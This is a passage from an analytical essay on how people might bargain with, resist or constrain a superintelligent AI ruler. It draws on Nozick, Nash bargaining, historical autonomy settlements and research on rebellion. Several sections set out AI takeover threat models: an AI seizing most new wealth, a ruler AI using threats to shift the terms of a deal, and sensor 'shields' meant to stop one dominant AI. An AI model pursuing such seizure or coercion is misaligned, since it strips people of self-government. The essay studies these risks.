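Nozick deliberately left out the controls on his central authority because he had nothing special to add to what others had written about federations and the separation of powers. That omission is forgivable in a plan for human government, but these controls are the most important part of a plan for a singleton. Alexander's story has the same gap. His islands stay free because the wizard, who could easily rule them, doesn't want to. Kukathas has no supreme authority to control, but then it is hard to see who would stop an island that built a dangerous AI. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give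 Us Utopia?* reports that Kukathas also rejects Nozick's claim that the framework amounts to a minimal state.

Even a well-behaved enforcer would leave some people dissatisfied. In *The framework for utopia*, Bader points out that Nozick lets people choose their community but not the framework that governs it, and that any framework imposes its ideals on people who would prefer a different one. The farmers and the region mostly want a different community, while the movement wants a different framework.

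*Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future* published by the Foresight Institute, proposes an enforcer made of "active shields", networks of sensors and robots that detect and stop attacks. Each part of the network would be designed not to trust the others, and if one part misused its force, the rest would combine to shut it down. The sensors would encrypt their records and reveal them only when they met criteria that everyone had accepted beforehand, much as a bomb-sniffing dog signals explosives and nothing else in the bag. Inspectors could then learn, without reading anyone's letters, that a data centre in the region was training a dangerous AI.

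The writers admit to a "great fear" that such a shield would itself be a permanent military takeover, and they have no simple answer to the danger that a country would attack a rival about to deploy one. A later chapter, *Welcome New Players*, extends this worry to a single dominant AI, because a country that believes a takeover is near has reason to strike first even if the takeover is impossible. Their design would have to be working before any system got far ahead, because an AI that was already dominant could build or alter all the parts meant to guard against it.

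### Leaving, and having somewhere to go

These designs rely heavily on the right to leave, because a strict community does less wrong to members who are free to go. But Nozick conceded that telling people to leave a community they dislike is a weaker answer than telling them not to join. A member may have spent decades making friends and building a farm there before the elders change the rules. Nozick suggested that people who join could insist on a contract requiring the community to pay them if it later changes its character. Children born into the community have no chance to ask for such a contract before becoming members.

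Nozick raised other problems without solving them. Suppose the farmers pay for a young woman to train as a vet, on the understanding that she will work for them, and she leaves as soon as she qualifies. She seems to owe them something. Alexander would tax people extra if they use a community's expensive schools and then move somewhere cheaper. He suggests that the united government could keep the money, so that people who leave don't have to fund a community that mistreated them. Whoever keeps the money, the charge makes leaving more expensive, so the agreement should cap it at an amount that a poor member could pay.

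The difficulty of moving also makes it hard to tell whether people are content. As Bader notes, members may stay in a community because they think it is the best available or because moving is too hard. If hardly anyone left the farming community, outsiders would learn little about whether its members were content unless leaving was easy. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's wish to protect conscience but think freedom to exit doesn't protect it enough. For example, a farmer who comes to believe that she must get AI treatment for her illness would have to act against her conscience or leave everyone she knows.

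In his 1997 essay *Cultural Toleration*, Kukathas accepted that communities might deny their members, including children, conventional medical care. In *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?* (2001), he acknowledged that a belief in individual freedom can lead to two different kinds of society, and that a lover of liberty would not necessarily accept either. Alexander does more for children by having every child in his archipelago attend a class in which an outside teacher describes the other communities and explains how to leave. An AI teacher would break the farmers' main condition, so the agreement would have to provide a human one.

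Kukathas (2013) observes in *Exit, freedom and gender* that the value of a right to leave also depends on the society outside and on the position of the person leaving. A farmer who quarrels with her elders can move to a city that the system runs. If she dislikes the system too, she has nowhere to go, and under a singleton the region as a whole would also have nowhere to go. An exit right under such a ruler should therefore guarantee that at least one place under human government will accept newcomers. The region could be that place if it agreed to take in people from elsewhere.

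It is less clear that the region could make its own residents obey its laws. Nozick allowed communities to impose strict rules partly because their members meet face to face and can own their land jointly. He thought a nation should let people opt out of its requirements, and a region of 1.5 million people is much more like a nation than a commune. On his view, a farming village could ban machines from its classrooms, but the region would have to let two residents take a private dispute to the system's courts if both preferred them.

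### What extra wealth can settle

Drexler's argument can be assessed with an example in which two parties each own half of the world's resources and value each doubling of their wealth equally. If resources grow a thousandfold, an even split gives each party 10.0 doublings, while a party that seized enough to raise its share to 90 per cent would get 10.8. If a failed seizure would leave it no richer than it was before the growth, it should try only if it thinks its chance of success is above 10.0/10.8, or about 92 per cent. If resources grew by only 50 per cent, an even split would give each party 0.58 doublings and a successful seizure would give 1.43, so a chance above 41 per cent would be enough.

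Growth therefore gives equals a strong reason to share, but it does much less to restrain a superintelligence. A system with a 95 per cent chance of winning would still gain by seizing most of the new wealth, unless fighting could destroy what it already had. Measured in doublings of wealth, going from an even split to 90 per cent is worth 0.85, however large the total is. Drexler recognises this in a 2024 essay of the same title on AI Prospects. He replies that people judge gains relative to what they have now, so someone with $100,000 a year would be far keener to reach $200,000 than to have $200 million instead of $100 million. That is plausible for people, but a machine might have quite different goals.

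The essay also concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem however rich everyone becomes. Greater wealth would make it easier to settle the region's taxes or pay for a flood barrier, but it would do little to settle who judges the region's court cases, and the farmers would not give up their schools for any amount of money.

### How a threat changes the terms

The region and the majority can both gain without any growth if they have different priorities. Suppose they are dividing control of the region's schools and of potentially dangerous computing. Full control of the schools is worth 8 to the region and 2 to the majority, and full control of the computing is worth 2 to the region and 8 to the majority. If they split control of both equally, each side gets 5. If the region takes the schools and the majority takes the computing, each gets 8.

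In 1950 Nash listed conditions that he thought a reasonable bargain should meet, including that it wastes no possible gain and treats the two sides alike if their positions are alike. He proved that the only settlement that meets them all is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement point, which is what each side gets without a deal. If that is 0 for both, the full trade has a product of 8 × 8 = 64, higher than any other division.

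Now suppose that if talks fail, the majority can impose its will through the system, which would be worth 7 to the majority and −1 to the region. The majority still keeps the computing. If the region controls a share *x* of the schools, it gets 8*x* and the majority gets 10 − 2*x*. The product of their gains is:

(8*x* + 1)(3 − 2*x*) = 3 + 22*x* − 16*x*²

The slope is 22 − 32*x*, which is zero when *x* = 11/16, or about 69 per cent. The threat of force alone changes the terms, raising the majority's payoff from 8 to 8.6 and lowering the region's from 8 to 5.5.

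| If talks fail | Majority's fallback | Region's fallback | Region's share of schools | Region gets | Majority gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can impose anything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 8 | 8 |
| The majority imposes its will | 7 | −1 | 69% | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| The majority imposes it more harshly | 7 | −5 | 44% | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| The majority imposes it, but people can leave | 7 | 3 | 94% | 7.5 | 8.1 |

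The harsher threat benefits the majority even though carrying it out would gain it nothing extra, so a ruler that bargains this way has an incentive to make refusal painful. An exit right has the opposite effect. If the region's people could leave for somewhere that was worth 3 to them, they would keep nearly all their schools without anyone having to move.

Nash's solution predicts what even-handed bargainers would accept, but it does not show that the result is fair. Rawls objected that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. A fairer agreement would specify what happens if talks fail, for instance by keeping the existing terms in force, though the commitment problem applies to that promise too.

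An exact share such as 69 per cent would also be hard to police. *Iterate the Game*, the last chapter of *Gaming the Future*, defends crude standards such as adulthood at 18, because their simplicity makes them stable. The region might do better to accept all the primary schools and none of the universities, even at some loss, because everyone could see if the system crossed that line.

### Agreements that governments have made

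The Åland Islands, between Sweden and Finland, have about 30,000 people, most of whom speak Swedish. When Finland became independent in 1917, the islanders wanted to join Sweden. They rejected Finland's 1920 offer of autonomy, and the dispute went to the League of Nations. In June 1921 the League's Council gave Finland the islands on condition that it protect the islanders' language, schools and land. Åland's parliament now controls education, health and policing, while Finland keeps the courts, foreign policy and most taxes. In general, only people with local citizenship may vote for that parliament or freely buy land.

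Finland cannot change Åland's autonomy law without the consent of Åland's parliament. This requirement has lasted for more than a century, though the League of Nations, which guaranteed the agreement, dissolved in 1946. So an agreement can survive the loss of its guarantor, at least when the stronger side is a democracy and a country like Sweden is nearby.

South Tyrol shows how a reasonable promise can fail because of the details of how it is carried out. Italy annexed this mostly German-speaking part of Austria after the First World War, and the Fascist government suppressed German schools. In September 1946, Italy and Austria agreed that the German speakers would have self-government and schooling in their own language. But Italy's 1948 statute gave most of the new powers to a larger region where Italian speakers were the majority. Protests and bombings followed, and Austria took the dispute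 to the United Nations in 1960. A second statute moved the main powers to the province of South Tyrol in 1972, and Austria declared the dispute settled in 1992.

South Tyrol now keeps roughly nine-tenths of the taxes raised there and divides public jobs among its language groups in proportion to their size. People who want those jobs have to declare which group they belong to, which is awkward for children of mixed families. The experience of 1948 shows that the agreement with the region in the test case must specify exactly which body holds each power. The region most wants its own system of courts, which neither Åland nor South Tyrol got, so they are weak precedents for that demand.

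The farmers' closest precedent is the school exemption in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), which the Amish won at the United States Supreme Court rather than through negotiation. Wisconsin had fined three fathers $5 each, and the Court sided with them because the Amish had a long religious tradition, trained their teenagers for farm life and supported themselves. The Court said a merely philosophical objection to modern society would not have been enough, so a secular group with the same wishes would have had a weaker claim. In 2025 the Court relied on *Yoder* when it sided with Maryland parents who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons that used storybooks with gay and transgender characters.

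The Amish population in North America has since grown to about 400,000. Most Amish children join the church as adults, perhaps because they like the life, or because eight years of school leave them poorly prepared for any other. Exemptions for the Amish have limits. Congress had already excused self-employed Amish from social security taxes on condition that they gave up the benefits, but in 1982 the Supreme Court refused to excuse an Amish employer from paying these taxes for his workers.

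Indigenous peoples have a different kind of protection, a right to give or withhold "free, prior and informed consent" to certain decisions that affect them. The UN General Assembly adopted a declaration containing this standard in September 2007 by 144 votes to 4, and the four opponents (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) later endorsed it. The declaration is not a binding treaty, but it bars governments from relocating indigenous peoples without their consent. For new laws and for projects on indigenous land, it requires governments to consult "in order to obtain" consent, and many governments take this to mean that they may go ahead without consent once they have asked. In November 2007, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further and ruled that Suriname needed the Saramaka people's consent for large projects that would greatly affect their territory.

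A signed agreement may do little for a group that cannot refuse. In May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blew up rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia that people had used as long as 46,000 years ago. The company had a permit from the state government and an agreement with the traditional owners, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people. The owners had no veto under state law, and they tried too late to stop the blast. The farmers could sign a similar agreement with the system and discover years later that a clause let it build on their land.

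Outside help seems to have mattered in these cases. Sweden and Austria spoke up for people who shared their languages, and a court that Wisconsin did not control heard the Amish case. Under a singleton, no neighbouring state could speak up for a region. Four cases are weak evidence, though, and writers tend to choose Åland and South Tyrol because they ended well.

### AI as a mediator

AI could help groups reach terms like these. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine. Small groups of British participants wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward those with the widest predicted support. Members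 criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms.

A later project tried similar methods in a real conflict. Andrew Konya, Luke Thorburn and colleagues described it in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (2025). Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, about 138 peacebuilders from both sides took part in several rounds of online discussion. At least 84 per cent of the participants on each side supported the resulting joint statements, which included demands to world leaders. This much agreement is impressive during a war, but peacebuilders were already looking for agreement, and endorsing a statement did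 not require anyone to give up land or power.

Mediators can help most when each side hides its priorities. In the bargaining example, the region might exaggerate how much it cares about computing to demand more in return for giving it up. If the majority did the same with schools, the two sides might settle for 5 each and never find the trade worth 8. A trusted mediator could learn each side's real values in confidence and propose the trade. The system itself would be a poor mediator because it is a party to the dispute and would learn exactly how little the region would accept.

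A very persuasive mediator might also get the weaker side to agree through persuasion alone. The region would be safer if it had its own AI negotiator, which the system could not alter, and if residents had to vote on the final text after a delay. The farmers would probably want human delegates.

### Terms for the three groups

| Group | What it would get | What it would accept | Main safeguard |
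|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | Human teachers and doctors, and no taxes for AI services they refuse | Exams and urgent medical care for children, and quarantine in epidemics | A veto over changes, and money for members who leave |
| Region | Its own laws, courts, police and schools, and a fixed share of its taxes | Inspection of large computing sites, and a neutral court for disputes with outsiders | Existing terms stand if talks fail, and only the region may reopen them |
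| Movement | Freedom to campaign and write ordinary software, and seats on the body that inspects advanced AI | No superintelligence without outside safety tests | The same tests apply to the system's own successors |

The farmers should be the easiest to satisfy, and even the payments to people who leave the community would cost little. If 2 per cent of the community left each year with $25,000 each, the total would be $100 million a year, or $10 for each of the 10 million people. The system would still need to set the amount carefully, since the elders could fairly complain if it offered their teenagers $500,000 to leave.

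The region's terms are less favorable to the system, but they give it inspections in return for self-government. The system would find it hardest to accept the clause that leaves the existing terms in force if talks fail, since it gains most from being able to change them. Trivedi and colleagues argue that any such arrangement works only while its members accept it as legitimate, and that they otherwise resist it, work around it or withdraw. The system therefore has some reason to accept the clause if it needs the region's willing help.

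The movement may be impossible to satisfy. Nozick called people who would force everyone into one kind of community "imperialistic" utopians, and he accepted that no framework of free communities could please them. Bader adds that they could still live by their own principles and would lose only the power to impose them on others. If the movement's members only want to live under a different AI, the system could let them run a tested and limited one in their own towns. But if they want their AI to replace the system everywhere, there is nothing to trade. Suppose control over superintelligence is worth 10 to each side, and the system can impose a ban that is worth 9.9 to the majority and −1 to the movement. Nash's bargaining solution then gives the movement no control.

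Many members might want something in between, a second system strong enough to restrain the first. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann would have some sympathy, since they want many AIs to check one another. The ruler could agree only by ceasing to be a singleton, and the other 9.7 million people would then have to live with the risk of war between two superintelligences.

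## Does rule by force provoke resistance and break-up among people?

If talks with the region or the movement fail, the ruler can still try to govern them by force. Many people would expect this to provoke rebellion and perhaps break the country apart. Political scientists have tested that expectation using the histories of several hundred ethnic groups and protest movements, and economists have tested small versions of it in laboratories. Most of the historical evidence concerns groups that live together in one territory, so it is more relevant to the region than to the farmers.

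### Groups shut out of power

Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010), in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, drew on nearly 100 experts to rate how much control each politically active ethnic group had over its national government in every year from 1946 to 2005. They also recorded whether an armed conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year broke out in the group's name. Their data contain 146 outbreaks in 29,519 group-years, where a group-year is one group in one year.

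| Position of the group | Share of years in which a conflict began |
|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 0.31% |
| Junior partner in government | 0.34% |
| No central power, but regional autonomy | 0.24% |
| No power at either level | 0.60% |
| Active discrimination by the state | 0.93% |
| Territory already declared independent | 3.99% |

Conflict began in 0.66 per cent of years for excluded groups and 0.23 per cent for groups in power. The second figure includes groups that ruled alone, which could not rebel against themselves. Without them it is 0.33 per cent, so excluded groups rebelled about twice as often. When the researchers allowed for group size, national income and earlier conflicts, excluded groups were about three times as likely to rebel. Groups that had lost power within the previous two years had roughly five times the usual chance of conflict.

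Even groups that faced active discrimination started a conflict in fewer than one year in a hundred. James Fearon and David Laitin argued in 2003 that grievances are far too common to explain civil wars, which are rare. In their view, rebellions start where the state is too poor or weak to stop them. The 2010 results are consistent with this, since conflict was also much more common in poor countries, but exclusion made a difference at every level of income.

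The main weakness is that Cederman and colleagues took each group's share of power as given. A government might exclude a group because it already expects that group to rebel. Exclusion and rebellion would then occur together even if exclusion did not cause rebellion.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Rulers usually repress people where they expect trouble, and they tend to grant autonomy to groups strong enough to demand it. Some invented numbers show how badly this can distort the evidence. Suppose there are 100 restless groups and 100 quiet ones. Without autonomy, 20 per cent of the restless groups and 4 per cent of the quiet ones would rebel. Autonomy halves both risks. If governments try to calm the restless groups by giving autonomy to 80 of them and to only 20 of the quiet ones, the number of rebellions is:

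- among the 100 groups with autonomy, 80 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.02 = 8.4;
- among the 100 groups without it, 20 × 0.20 + 80 × 0.04 = 7.2.

Autonomy appears to make rebellion more likely, though it actually halves the risk. Now suppose that autonomy has no effect at all, and that governments give it to 80 quiet groups and only 20 restless ones because they are afraid of strengthening an enemy. The number of rebellions is:

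- among the groups with autonomy, 20 × 0.20 + 80 × 0.04 = 7.2;
- among the groups without it, 80 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.04 = 16.8.

This time autonomy appears to prevent more than half of all rebellions, though it does nothing.

Philip Roessler found that some African leaders shut out rival ethnic groups to stop them from plotting a coup from inside the government. Other governments have made concessions to the groups they feared most. Because rulers respond to threats they expect, it is hard to measure whether exclusion or repression provokes resistance. If many police move into a town before a riot, the riot may look like a response to the police. If they arrest the organisers early enough, there may be no riot for a researcher to count.

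Researchers can remove some of this distortion by following the same group before and after a change, comparing groups that look alike in other respects, or finding cases where something close to chance decided who got the harsher treatment. The last method is usually the most convincing.

### Taking self-rule away

Losing self-rule may anger people more than never having had it. Earlier studies had mostly compared groups that had autonomy with all groups that did not. *Lost Autonomy, Nationalism and Separatism* (Siroky and Cuffe, 2015) divides the groups without autonomy into those that never had it and those that lost it. Siroky and Cuffe expected groups that never had autonomy to lack leaders and organisation, and groups that still had it to have both but also a good deal to lose. They expected groups that had lost it to have a grievance, experienced leaders, and good reason to distrust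 the government's future promises.

Kosovo fits this account well. Its Albanian majority had wide autonomy within Yugoslavia from 1974, and the province was fairly peaceful until Slobodan Milošević's government revoked that autonomy in 1990. Leaders and organisations from the years of self-rule then ran a long campaign of civil disobedience. As people lost patience with it, the Kosovo Liberation Army gained recruits for an armed struggle. Southern Sudan fits less well, because it had already fought a civil war before gaining autonomy in the 1970s. But after the government in Khartoum dismantled that autonomy in 1983, a second war killed about three times as many people as the first, and the south eventually became independent.

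Siroky and Cuffe studied 324 groups at five-year intervals between 1960 and 2000. Groups that had lost autonomy were about twice as likely to pursue separation as other groups. The difference between groups that still had autonomy and groups that had never had it was much less consistent.

The order of events is hard to establish. A government may abolish a regional parliament because separatism is already growing there, and the study's measure of separatism came from a dataset that sorts movements into broad periods. Siroky and Cuffe checked the dates case by case and got similar results when they compared groups with similar characteristics, but they acknowledge that they cannot be certain every group was quiet before it lost its autonomy. They also count some conquests as losses of autonomy, including that of Tibet, which they date to 1949 although Tibet had in practice been independent.

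Germann and Sambanis (2020), in *Political Exclusion, Lost Autonomy, and Escalating Conflict over Self-Determination*, had better data on timing. From a list of 464 movements for self-rule between 1945 and 2012, they matched 289 to data on ethnic groups' access to power. They studied what makes a group begin to demand self-rule peacefully and what makes a peaceful demand turn violent, and in both cases looked at whether the group had lost autonomy in the previous two years.

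| Event | After a recent loss of autonomy | In other years |
|---|---|---|
| A group begins a peaceful campaign for self-rule | 13 of 171 group-years (7.6%) | 179 of 23,516 (0.8%) |
| A peaceful campaign turns violent, including repeat conflicts | 14 of 69 (20.3%) | 145 of 6,616 (2.2%) |
| A peaceful campaign turns violent for the first time | 6 of 43 (14.0%) | 71 of 4,728 (1.5%) |

These differences are large, but some depend on very few cases. With other factors taken into account, a recent loss of autonomy was associated with a rise in the yearly risk of violence from about 2 to 12 per cent when repeat conflicts were included. For first conflicts, the increase was only about 3 percentage points, and it was no longer statistically clear when the researchers compared groups within the same country. Six outbreaks are too few for a precise estimate. Germann and Sambanis say that they have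 not shown cause and effect.

Older losses of autonomy, some dating back to 1800, made peaceful campaigns more likely but had no clear link to violence. Exclusion from national government was only weakly linked to the start of peaceful campaigns, perhaps because excluded groups often try to get into the government instead of away from it. Once a campaign existed, however, exclusion raised the yearly risk of a first outbreak of violence from 0.7 to 2.2 per cent. A group with nobody in the cabinet may conclude that peaceful methods will not work. National poverty also reliably predicted which campaigns would turn violent, but mountains and oil, which researchers often use to explain civil wars, did not.

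Two-thirds of the 464 movements never became violent. In the matched data, the movements that became violent had first made peaceful demands for an average of nine years, so most governments had plenty of time to respond.

### Autonomy before and after a war

The break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia in the early 1990s damaged the reputation of autonomy. Both countries had drawn internal borders around ethnic groups, and critics concluded that self-rule gives separatists a parliament, a budget and a ready-made government. Cederman, Hug and colleagues (2015), in *Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict*, thought these critics had focused too much on places where fighting had already started and overlooked places where autonomy kept the peace. Åland, which gained its autonomy without a war, is the kind of case they meant.

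The data covered 1946 to 2009 and included 136 outbreaks of conflict over territory. Such conflicts began in 0.95 per cent of years for groups with neither autonomy nor a place in national government, and in 0.45 per cent for groups that had autonomy but no place in national government. Autonomy cut the odds of rebellion by about three-quarters among groups that had not fought the government before. The estimated cut was only a little over a quarter for groups that had, and could easily have been due to chance.

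Several things could explain why autonomy does less after a war. People have relatives to avenge, and former fighters still have weapons and contacts. Wars also split movements into factions, so an offer that would have satisfied nearly everyone ten years earlier may satisfy only the moderates. In 1996 the Moro National Liberation Front accepted autonomy in the southern Philippines, but the more radical Moro Islamic Liberation Front rejected the deal and kept fighting.

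After a conflict, a share in national government seems to work better, because it gives former rebels something to lose if the country falls apart. When Nigeria defeated the breakaway state of Biafra in 1970, it declared an amnesty and took members of the Igbo people, who had led the secession, back into the civil service. More than forty years later, war had not returned along the same lines. Cederman and colleagues therefore recommend combining autonomy with seats in national government, though the evidence for this is not strong. Groups with both did better after a conflict than groups with autonomy alone, but a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in six even if the seats made no difference.

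The 2015 study also addressed the selection problem by using colonial history, which made some groups more likely to have autonomy without otherwise affecting the risk of rebellion. British officials often governed through local chiefs, whereas French officials preferred to govern from the centre, so large groups in former British colonies were more likely to end up with autonomy than similar groups in former French ones. When the study used only this source of variation, the calming effect of autonomy was much stronger. This suggests that governments had mostly been giving autonomy to restless groups, as in the first invented example, and that simple comparisons understate its calming effect.

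The test is clever but not very strong. The statistical link between colonial history and autonomy was weak, and the sample was too small to properly separate groups with a past conflict from those without one. British rule may also have left large groups with other advantages, such as wealth or army positions, which could affect rebellion directly.

Autonomy may also work worse at some times than its average effect suggests. Juon and Bochsler (2023), in *The Wrong Place at the Wrong Time?*, point out that the cases where autonomy seemed to fuel conflict were often countries changing their form of government, while the reassuring results came from averaging such periods with stable ones. Autonomy may also move violence into the region instead of ending it. *Territorial Autonomy and the Tradeoff between Civil and Communal Violence* (2024) describes a risk that groups within an autonomous region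 will fight over who controls the regional government and its money. In the test case, the region could be at peace with the ruler and still face conflict with the fifth of its people who might prefer the system's courts.

### Mass campaigns against governments

People who reject a government can resist it without taking up arms. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupying power or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mainly to the larger number of people who take part in nonviolent campaigns. Parents, pensioners and civil servants can join a strike or a boycott but will rarely join a guerrilla army, and a ruler finds it harder to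 keep the loyalty of police whose families are in the crowd.

Chenoweth later noticed that almost no campaign in the data had failed once 3.5 per cent of the population actively took part at its peak. In a population of 10 million, that is 350,000 people. The movement has 300,000 members, and the region has more than four times the number required. But the figure describes past campaigns and is not a law. Chenoweth has since named exceptions, including Bahrain, where a very large uprising failed in 2011.

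Campaigns for secession succeeded far less often. None of the nonviolent ones in the original data succeeded, and only 4 of the 41 violent ones did. A government can survive the departure of an unpopular president, and many officials may welcome it, but most will resist losing part of the country. People in a breakaway region also have less influence over soldiers from elsewhere.

Success has become rarer too. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, down from about 65 per cent in the 1990s. Only 8 per cent of violent campaigns had succeeded since 2010. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. Chenoweth suggests that movements came to rely too much on street demonstrations, which are quick to organise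 online, and too little on strikes and patient organising. Governments also learned from one another how to divide movements and wait them out. Older success rates are therefore a poor guide to a new campaign's chances.

Selection also affects these figures. People may choose peaceful methods where they think the ruler will hesitate to shoot, and violent ones where peaceful protest has already failed. Campaigns entered the data only after they had grown to a certain size, so if a government stopped a movement early by arresting its first fifty organisers, the data would not record a failed campaign. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the list omitted some campaigns and counted movements as nonviolent even when their supporters rioted or threw stones. The figures compare how campaigns fare once they exist, so they cannot show whether harsh rule caused them.

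### Shells in Chechnya and bombs in Vietnam

Two studies of much more extreme force reached opposite results. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) examined Russian artillery fire in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005. Most earlier research had concluded that shelling civilians backfires, because it creates grievances and drives survivors to the rebels for protection. Lyall paired shelled villages with similar unshelled ones and compared rebel attacks before and after the shelling. He argued that much of the fire was close to random, because some was meant only to harass and some came from drunken soldiers.

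Rebel attacks fell by 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others. Lyall also found no sign that deadlier or more destructive shelling provoked more retaliation and, if anything, it was associated with less.

Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín, in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), studied American bombing in South Vietnam, where the grading of hamlets created something close to an experiment. Officials answered 169 questions about each hamlet, and a computer program turned the answers into a security score, then rounded it to one of five grades. Air force planners were more likely to bomb hamlets with worse grades. Two hamlets with almost identical scores could therefore get different grades, and the one with the worse grade would get more bombs for no reason connected with the people in it.

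Bombing strengthened the communist insurgents, the Viet Cong. An average amount of bombing, compared with none, raised the chance that a hamlet had a local guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points. The average across all hamlets was 38 per cent. Bombing also made Viet Cong attacks more likely, weakened local government, and reduced membership of non-communist civic groups. Dell and Querubín also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between American army and marine commands. The army relied on heavy firepower, while the marines put more effort into protecting villages and helping them develop. The Viet Cong attacked less on the marines' side, though the two services may have differed in other ways.

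The findings from Chechnya and Vietnam may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Lyall counted attacks, whereas Dell and Querubín also recorded who was organising in the hamlet. Rebels who have just won over a village may have nobody left there to attack, so fewer attacks need not mean less support. A comparison of neighbouring villages over a short period would also miss any angry survivors who joined the rebels and fought elsewhere, or who waited several years to fight.

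The balance of power may matter more. Stathis Kalyvas argued in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that indiscriminate violence usually backfires because it removes the reason to obey. If the army may shell a village whatever its people do, they are no safer for staying loyal. But they have a reason to switch sides only if the rebels can protect them. North Vietnam backed the Viet Cong with supply routes and a regular army. The Chechen rebels were much weaker by 2000 and faced a huge Russian force in a small territory, so villagers might reasonably have begged them to stay away.

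This explanation fits both cases, but so would many others, because there are only two cases. The two wars also differed in terrain, ideology and how long the violence lasted. The Vietnamese result rests on the stronger method, because comparing places on either side of a rounding line is closer to a random experiment than comparing villages that a researcher judged to be alike. Neither study measured how people respond to milder coercion, such as fines or closing a school.

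### Control in the laboratory

Experiments can deal with selection because the researcher decides who faces control. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave 120 points to one player, who chose how many to pass to a second player, the "boss". Each point passed on was worth two to the boss. The boss could leave the decision to the first player or require a minimum number of points.

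| Minimum the boss could require | Average payment when the boss left it free | Average payment when the boss required the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

A minimum of 5 points cut the average payment by half. It forced a little more out of the few selfish players but offended many of the generous ones, who saw it as distrust. Players did not hold back when the experimenters set the minimum themselves, so they seem to have resented the boss's decision to impose a minimum more than the minimum itself. A minimum of 20 caused almost no loss, because it compelled most of what people would have given freely.

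Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) found a smaller effect when they repeated the two milder versions four times with 476 participants. Some people gave less when the boss controlled them, but usually not by enough to outweigh what control gained from everyone else. Control seems to offend some people, and whether it helps the ruler probably depends on how many are offended and how much the ruler needs their goodwill.

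Schmelz later found a similar reaction to real policies. In the spring of 2020 she asked about 4,800 people in Germany whether they would accept measures against COVID-19, including a vaccine and a contact-tracing app. Many were willing if the measure was voluntary, but fewer were if the government enforced it, especially among those who did not trust the government. However, some people who say in a survey that they will refuse an order obey it when it comes.

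People may also follow a rule better when they have chosen it. This is hard to test outside a laboratory, because groups that vote for a rule probably include more people who already like it. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) addressed this problem with an experiment in *Institutions and Behavior*. Participants played a game in which each person gained by cheating, whatever the other player did, though both were better off if neither cheated. Groups of four then voted on whether to fine cheats. A computer decided at random whether to count the votes or choose for the group.

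Some groups therefore had a fine they had voted for, while others had the same fine imposed by the computer. The researchers knew how everyone had voted, so they could compare people with the same preferences. The fine increased cooperation about 40 per cent more when the group had chosen it.

The participants were American students playing for small sums, and people elsewhere may react differently. When Björn Vollan and colleagues (2017) ran a related experiment in China, people cooperated more under an imposed rule than under one chosen by vote, which the researchers linked to participants' respect for authority. The American result also doesn't show that people who lose a vote come to support its outcome, and a vote among four students on a fine is very different from one in which 8 million people impose a ruler on the region.

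### What a human ruler could expect

The clearest warning for human rulers is against taking back self-rule that a group already has. Three studies support this, but all three drew on the same data about ethnic groups and power, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The laboratory results and the evidence from the bombing in Vietnam add some support for the broader idea that people cooperate less with a ruler who imposes rule on them. The size of this effect varies a great deal, and the evidence from Chechnya suggests that a ruler with overwhelming force can sometimes reduce open resistance, at least for a while and with terrible suffering for the people living there.

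If a human government ruled the region without giving it autonomy or a share of national power, and faced the average risk for such groups of 0.95 per cent a year, the chance of at least one armed conflict over 50 years would be about 38 per cent. With autonomy, at 0.45 per cent a year, it would be about 20 per cent. These are rough averages over very different countries, and because of the selection problem, autonomy might account for more or less of the difference. Rule by force would carry a serious risk of war, but the government would more likely than not avoid one. If war broke out, the record of violent secession suggests that the region would probably lose.

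## Would resistance matter against a superintelligent ruler?

Human rulers have reason to fear disobedience even when they would win a war against their subjects, because they depend on millions of people doing their jobs. A superintelligent ruler with enough machines might depend on hardly anyone. The history of human resistance is therefore more relevant the more such a ruler still needs people, and that need would change as it gained power.

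### Why human rulers need obedience

Abiri quotes Beetham's warning that rule without legitimacy needs "omnipresent" coercion. But no police force can watch everyone, so governments rely on most people to obey most laws when nobody is looking. Cromartie goes further, arguing that a despot who ruled only by terror could control only what he could supervise in every detail, and that his regime would collapse within days in a society with many kinds of expert.

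The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of resistance on this dependence. In *How Nonviolent Struggle Works*, Sharp (2013) argues that all of a ruler's power comes from the people who obey. Guards can drag a man to jail, but he has obeyed only if he walks there. Force can move people, hold them still or take their property, but most of what a ruler wants requires people to act. For example, shooting men who refuse to dig a ditch does not get the ditch dug.

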